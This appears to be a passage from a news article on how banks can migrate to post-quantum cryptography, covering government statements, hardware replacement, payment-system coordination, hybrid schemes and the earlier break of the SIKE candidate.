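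The US government has so far offered banks little beyond encouragement. The Paypers reports that the joint statement lists financial services among the critical sectors and promises closer engagement, but gives no technical requirements or dates. The statement builds on a June 2026 executive order meant to speed up the federal government's own migration.

A bank's first job is to find out where it uses cryptography, including in products it buys. It can then start with connections that carry long-lived secrets, since anything recorded before the switch stays exposed. Signatures can usually follow, but the ones built into hardware need early attention because the equipment lasts so long. A payment terminal bought in 2027 without post-quantum signatures could still be in use in 2037. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* says the NSA wants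 owners of government systems to write the new standards into their purchasing rules and to plan for replacing hardware they can't update, which is good advice for a bank too.

Whitehouse told reporters that about 70% of internet traffic in Britain already has post-quantum protection. Browser makers and cloud companies probably did most of that work, and the figure is weak evidence of progress on banks' private systems or on signatures. A bank can't switch its payment messages to post-quantum cryptography alone, because the receiving bank has to be able to check them. The operators of the main payment systems will therefore have to set dates for everyone to switch.

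Switching to new cryptographic methods too quickly is also risky, because they have had less scrutiny than old ones and some have failed badly. During NIST's earlier competition, researchers completely broke one candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. If every bank adopted the same new method and somebody then broke it, all of them would be exposed at once. Central banks worry most about this kind of shared weakness.

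The review panel recommends combining two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, although this makes messages larger and connections slower. It also advises building systems in which engineers can replace one scheme without rebuilding everything around it. The panel wants NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, even if some are less efficient.

Gongora's team at De Montfort University, which develops post-quantum software, has often talked to organisations about upgrading. The organisations accept that the threat is real and that they must act, but then ask whether they could wait a few more years. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor warns in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that organisations with few resources may struggle to move quickly. A small bank that buys nearly all its software can do little except ask its suppliers when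 they will upgrade, and look for another supplier if they don't have a date.
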